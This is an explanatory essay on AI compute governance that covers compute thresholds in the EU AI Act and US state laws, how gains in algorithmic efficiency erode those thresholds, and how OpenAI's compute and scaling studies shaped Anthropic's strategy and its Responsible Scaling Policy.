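- **It is excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Nobody can do the same with a published algorithm, as the US government learned in the 1970s when it failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.
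- **It is quantifiable.** Regulators can count chips and look up how fast they are. They have no comparable way to measure the talent of a research team.
- **It comes from few suppliers.** Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

Governments could instead regulate how people use finished models, as they do with most products. Sastry and colleagues expect this to be necessary but insufficient. Training a model takes a large data centre, but a single copy of the finished model runs on a small amount of hardware, so someone who steals it can run it out of a regulator's sight.

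Sastry and colleagues see three uses for control over compute. The first is monitoring. Cloud companies could report customers who rent very large amounts, and an international registry could record who owns each advanced AI chip. Compute data would also help governments forecast AI progress, and the paper cites Cotra's biological anchors as an example. The second use is allocation, or deciding who gets compute. The NAIRR and export controls already do this. A more radical version is a "compute reserve", which would buy up most new AI chips and release them at a pace that society could handle.

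The third use is enforcement through hardware. Manufacturers could limit how many chips work together, or build chips that stop working unless a regulator renews their licence. Large training runs could require approval from several parties, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. Sastry and colleagues call these ideas highly speculative and disagree among themselves about which of their proposals would be desirable. Hackers could exploit a remote off switch, and an authoritarian government could misuse a detailed record of who computes what. Because of these risks, the researchers would exempt consumer hardware, which is feasible for now because only about one in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022 was a high-end AI chip for data centres.

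### Thresholds in law

Governments have so far preferred a simpler tool, the compute threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the US government about any training run above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Models trained mainly on biological sequences might help someone design a pathogen, so their threshold was a thousand times lower. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations when Biden issued the order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state law still uses the 10^26 threshold.

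| Rule | Training compute | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | in force for general-purpose models since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological models) | revoked in January 2025 |

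Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is not so risky, and the Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

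SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

None of these laws refers to OpenAI's studies. They count compute per model, as Amodei and Hernandez did, but this alone does not establish influence. They also face the same problem of how to count it. A gap like the one between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's figures for AlphaGo Zero could decide whether a developer has any duties under these laws.

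### How quickly thresholds go out of date

A fixed threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways, corresponding to OpenAI's two trends. As training runs grow, the threshold covers more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Regulators might struggle to supervise that many, and some of those models will be unremarkable by then. But as algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capabilities while staying below the threshold.

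The second effect is easy to calculate. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a result that needs 10^26 FLOP today needs only 10^25 after

1 / log10(g) years.

The answer depends heavily on which estimate of algorithmic progress one believes. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to a run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP:

| Efficiency gain per year | Source of the estimate | From 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | From 5 × 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
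|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68× | Hernandez and Brown | 4.4 years | 7.5 years |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 2.1 years | 3.6 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI's newsletter | 1 year | 1.7 years |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 10 months | 1.4 years |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted mean | 7 months | 11 months |

The last two rows come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to match an *existing* capability falls. For each of several scores on a general index of AI ability, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The median of these lines gives 16-fold progress a year. A weighted average gives 60-fold, but the weights are subjective. The paper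 forecasts about 20-fold progress for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. A tenfold fall in compute would take 3.3 years at the low end of that interval and five months at the high end.

Catching up is the right thing for a regulator to measure, since the worry is that someone below the threshold will match a model that was above it. But the 60-fold figure probably overstates the danger, because developers can tune their models to do well on the tests behind an index. They can also use distillation, which works only if somebody has already built a larger model to copy.

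Even at the slowest estimated rate of algorithmic progress, a developer could now match GPT-4 using less compute than the EU's threshold. Sastry and colleagues use an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, released in March 2023, which puts it just over the threshold. Matching it today would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at Hernandez and Brown's rate, or about 3 × 10^23 at 3-fold progress per year.

### Is training compute the right thing to regulate?

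Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher who co-wrote "Toward Trustworthy AI Development", has become a leading critic of compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which makes fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". There is good evidence that the link is uncertain. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. Researchers with one graphics chip and $200 removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2. Sastry and colleagues report both cases themselves and accept that compute governance cannot deal with models like these.

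Training-compute thresholds also leave out the compute that a model uses when it runs. A developer could train a reasoning model below the threshold and make up the difference by letting it work longer on each problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could break the whole approach. The substitution has limits, since a GPT-4-level model might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times more compute per answer. Adding this compute to the legal count would not be a simple fix, because the same model would be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, depending on how much compute each used.

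Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds for a narrower purpose, as a first filter that picks out models worth a closer look. Regulators should then use other evidence, such as tests of what the model can do. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), they call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided", because the two work together. This answers the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models well, but it does less about dangerous models below the threshold, which would not be selected for testing. The EU's power to add such models helps if the Commission hears about them.

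Heim and Koessler also consider effective compute a highly promising alternative to raw compute. Using it would bring Hernandez and Brown's concept into regulation and, in principle, keep efficiency gains from weakening the threshold. But such a threshold would be very hard to enforce, because a regulator would need to know how efficient each developer's methods are. Companies keep those methods secret, and even industry-wide estimates of efficiency gains range from less than 2-fold to 60-fold a year.

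A different reply, made by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown in 2023 and relied on by Sastry and colleagues, is that efficiency helps the leaders too. If a new method makes training ten times more efficient, a small developer can match last year's best model, but the company with the most compute can use the same method to build a better one. As long as more compute keeps improving models, the most capable ones will come from a few companies with very large training runs, and a compute threshold will cover them. Those companies will also usually be the first to discover a new danger. Governments can then use the time before others catch up to prepare, for example by directing compute towards defences against cyberattacks and pandemics.

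How reassuring this is depends on the kind of danger. Thresholds work well if the worry is that one company will gain a decisive lead, because that depends on its position relative to everyone else. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains just as dangerous after better models exist, so a threshold only delays the danger, by roughly the times in the table above. Four years might be enough to develop and distribute a defence, but seven months almost certainly isn't. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year. Regulators can lower them, but each reduction brings in smaller developers and more harmless models.

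All these calculations assume that efficiency improves at the same rate whether or not compute grows. If many improvements help mainly in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a cap on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought, estimates that with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, the compute needed for a given result would have halved about every 13 months, compared with 7 months when training runs were growing. A tenfold fall would then take 3.6 years instead of 1.9, and most of the progress at fixed compute comes from the one-time switch to the Transformer.

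A draft treaty from MIRI would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. MIRI expected efficiency to improve threefold a year and concluded that the treaty would also have to restrict research on algorithms, which it admits would normally be a bad idea. If Forethought is right, the cap depends less on such restrictions.

A proposal called AI 2040 would do the opposite, letting training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. This looks worse because larger runs make good algorithms easier to find. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might beat older networks a hundredfold at today's scale, an advantage researchers would be very unlikely to miss. Forethought's evidence comes mostly from pretraining, and it is still uncertain how far it applies to reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress.

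## How the ideas carried into Anthropic's strategy

The three main researchers on the two studies and the leaders of the work on scaling laws all left OpenAI for Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021.

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Role at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | "AI and Compute", scaling laws | co-founder and chief executive |
| Tom Brown | "AI and Efficiency", scaling laws, GPT-3 | co-founder, chief compute officer |
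| Jared Kaplan | scaling laws (joint lead) | co-founder, chief science officer |
| Sam McCandlish | scaling laws (joint lead) | co-founder, former chief technology officer |
| Jack Clark | extended version of "AI and Compute" | co-founder, long the head of policy |
| Danny Hernandez | both studies | researcher |

OpenAI kept the ideas too and went on building larger models. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, whom Koehler and colleagues also credit with "AI and Compute", stayed there when the others left. Anthropic differed in arguing that scaling was a reason to do safety research on the largest models.

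### A curve to plan with

For "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", Kaplan, McCandlish and their colleagues trained Transformers of many sizes and measured their loss, the error in predicting the next piece of text. If a developer divides its compute well between model size and data, the loss follows a power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant, about 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop/s-days. Multiplying compute by ten lowers the loss by about 11%, wherever the developer starts on the curve.

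A laboratory can therefore fit the curve to small training runs and estimate the loss of a large model before training it. For GPT-3's 3,600 petaflop/s-days, the formula gives a loss of about 1.76. The GPT-3 paper reported that the trend continued for another two orders of magnitude with only small deviations. The laws also suggested how to use additional compute. With ten times more, a laboratory should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times more data. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper later corrected this advice. Kaplan and his colleagues had already noticed that their formulas contradicted one another at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute.

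The curve predicts loss, but not what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Anthropic later ran into this problem when it tried to write safety rules.

### The case for frontier safety research

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) starts from the finding in "AI and Compute" that the compute used to train the largest models was growing tenfold a year. Scaling laws then showed that more compute makes models predictably better. Models had already overcome some expected obstacles, such as logical reasoning, and training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope. Anthropic concluded that AI might equal or exceed human performance at most intellectual tasks within a decade.

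By 2023 the compute used in the largest training runs was no longer growing tenfold a year, and Anthropic expected it to grow about fourfold a year. That is about 1,000-fold over five years, compared with 100,000-fold under the old trend. The forecast has held up fairly well. Anthropic estimated that the best models of early 2023 used 50 times GPT-3's compute. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 32 times as much as those models, compared with 25 times at the forecast pace.

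Predicting ability from compute was much less certain. A 250-fold increase in compute had produced most of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so Anthropic expected a larger increase to produce a larger improvement. It admitted that judging the size of that improvement required intuition, and claimed only that broadly human-level AI had a greater than 10% chance of arriving within ten years. That estimate did not include algorithmic progress, although Anthropic explained in a footnote that growth in spending, hardware and algorithms must be multiplied together, which is the reasoning behind effective compute.

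Anthropic argued that if progress is this fast, safety researchers need to work on frontier models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. Researchers also need large models to see how safety properties change with scale, and to get convincing evidence of danger if these models turn out to be very dangerous. Anthropic added that outside access is not enough for some of this work, so a safety-minded institution has to develop frontier models itself.

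These are good reasons to have large models, but they don't support being the first to build them as strongly, because most would still apply to a company a year behind its competitors. Anthropic was briefly closer to that position after it trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022, because it initially used the model for safety research instead of releasing it.

### Effective compute in the Responsible Scaling Policy

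Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the original promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. To help keep that promise, the first version required Anthropic to test models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements made after training.

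To measure effective compute this way, a developer uses a scaling law in reverse. It measures a model's loss and calculates how much compute the developer's older methods would have needed to reach that loss. On the 2020 curve, a fourfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 7%. Unlike a regulator, Anthropic has the data to do this for its own models.

The first version also called for a buffer, so that tests would give warning when a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach a dangerous threshold. After a year, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. Anthropic could not use the scaling laws to work out how much more compute a model that failed a dangerous task would need to succeed at it.

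Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024) dropped the fixed buffer. It kept the fourfold rule but allowed six months of post-training improvements between full assessments, partly because the three-month schedule had led to rushed tests. The LessWrong discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* includes the objection that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due, which is less strict than a firm six-month deadline.

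The new version also used effective compute to define a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A footnote that *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes estimates the average growth since 2018:

4.2 (compute) × 2.8 (algorithms) × 3 (post-training) ≈ 35-fold a year

Growth of roughly 1,000-fold in one year, or two years' worth at that rate, would count as a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had kept Hernandez and Brown's concept but not OpenAI's numbers. Its figure for algorithms matches Ho and colleagues' estimate, and its figure for post-training is informal. At these rates, a fourfold increase takes five to seven months, depending on whether post-training is counted, so the two triggers for testing would have been reached at about the same time.

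Version 3.0 replaced this system in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective since July, requires a risk report every three to six months and a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model. It no longer includes the fourfold rule, and it mentions effective compute only in a footnote explaining its threshold of doubling the rate of AI progress. If compute and efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold, and doubled progress would mean roughly 81-fold growth. To cross the threshold, the acceleration must also plausibly come from the automation of research. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

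In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from them were low. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for doubled progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic could use the fourfold rule to decide when to run tests, but not to determine whether its models had met a threshold.

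### DeepSeek and the price of training

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had reported spending only about $6 million to train V3, the model R1 was built on. Nvidia's share price fell about 17%, and some people doubted that US controls on chip exports still made sense. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied that falling costs were normal. Amodei cited a 2020 paper by "my team", in which Hernandez and Brown put algorithmic progress at 1.68-fold a year. Amodei guessed that the rate was now about fourfold. The essay is a documented case of Hernandez and Brown's result being used in an argument about national policy.

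Whether DeepSeek was on trend depends on Amodei's guess that a year's progress cuts costs by a factor of four. He expected V3 to cost about eight times less than US models from a year earlier, combining that factor with a factor of two because V3 was weaker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost Anthropic a few tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $30 million, V3 would be expected to cost a little under $4 million, and DeepSeek's $6 million is unremarkable. At the slower 2020 rate, V3 would be expected to cost about $9 million, which puts DeepSeek ahead of the trend.

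*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that Amodei's fourfold figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40% until its engineers fix the problem. The fix looks like a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but it only makes the new chips usable, and multiplying that gain by the growth in compute counts some of their capacity twice. The essay also argues that efficiency is unlikely to have improved fourfold a year for seven years, which would be a gain of about 16,000-fold. Amodei may have meant only the current rate.

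Amodei mainly argued that efficiency gains make companies spend more on training. In the essay's example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. If a new method doubles efficiency, the model that solves 40% costs $5 million. Amodei expected companies to put the savings into smarter models, and usually to raise their budgets as well.

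The example justifies larger budgets only if later percentage points are worth more than earlier ones. Doubling efficiency adds about six points at every level of spending, while spending ten times more still adds 20. If every point is worth the same, the last dollar buys as much as before, and the best budget doesn't change. Amodei believes later points are worth more, which is plausible because a model that can do almost all of a job may replace a worker when one that does 60% cannot. But this is an assumption about the market for AI and does not follow from scaling laws.

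The record since 2020 is consistent with Amodei's argument. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year, much faster than chips have become cheaper, so the leading companies have increased their training budgets even as algorithms improved. That does not show that efficiency caused the increase, because growing revenue and eager investors could also have caused it.

The argument matters for export controls because it implies that efficient methods do not replace chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown had argued this about compute thresholds, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* makes the same point. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) calls for tighter controls even though it puts the efficiency gain over 12 years at about 262,000-fold. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*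 (2025) suggests instead that the controls may be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to be more efficient.

Amodei answers that DeepSeek was not very short of chips. It reportedly had 50,000 from Nvidia's Hopper generation, perhaps a half to a third as many as the major US companies. This explains DeepSeek's success in 2025, but it does not refute Brookings, since more effective controls would create the scarcity that Brookings describes. Gundlach and colleagues' findings give Amodei some support, because if the most important improvements help more in larger training runs, a company with few chips gains less from them. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the question, since his company competes with DeepSeek.

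### Did the studies shape the strategy?

The founders of Anthropic believed in scaling before they measured the growth in compute. By Anthropic's account, "some of us noticed that larger AI systems were consistently smarter" in the mid-2010s, guessed that total training compute might matter most, and only then plotted its growth. Amodei, who entered the field in 2014, has also described writing a document in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Both accounts were given after scaling had proved successful, but they make it unlikely that "AI and Compute" gave Anthropic's founders the idea, although it did help them quantify it.

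The evidence for the scaling laws' influence is stronger. Anthropic writes that they partly justified the effort to train GPT-3. But the team also wanted models that could read and write, because these would make it easier to study how AI might engage with human values.

Critics see this history as a reason to distrust Anthropic. Some argue that by publishing the scaling laws and GPT-3, the team showed competitors what to build. Training compute grew faster before the scaling laws than after them, which is evidence against the simplest version of this argument. But the papers may have drawn money towards language models in particular, and nobody knows how long competitors would otherwise have taken. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the complaint that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company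 would not push the frontier, and that it later released models that did.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts part of the criticism, that being ahead "also accelerates the field". But he argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which others copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which practice had attracted them. Those companies usually then took more interest in it. This argument gives the reason to lead that "Core views on AI safety" lacked. However, Amodei adds that companies that are not in the lead can also have this effect, though less powerfully, so the case for leading depends on whether the extra influence outweighs the extra acceleration.

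The 2026 rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy shows how competition limits this strategy. Anthropic no longer promises to meet its strictest safety standards regardless of what other developers do, because if it paused alone, the least careful developers might set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments a company won't follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

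In autumn 2026 Amodei began to argue that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to Parekh (2026, *AI*), it will also delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

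At the growth rate since 2020, the compute used in the largest training runs rises by about 20% in six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Over six generations of models, the waits would total 12 weeks.
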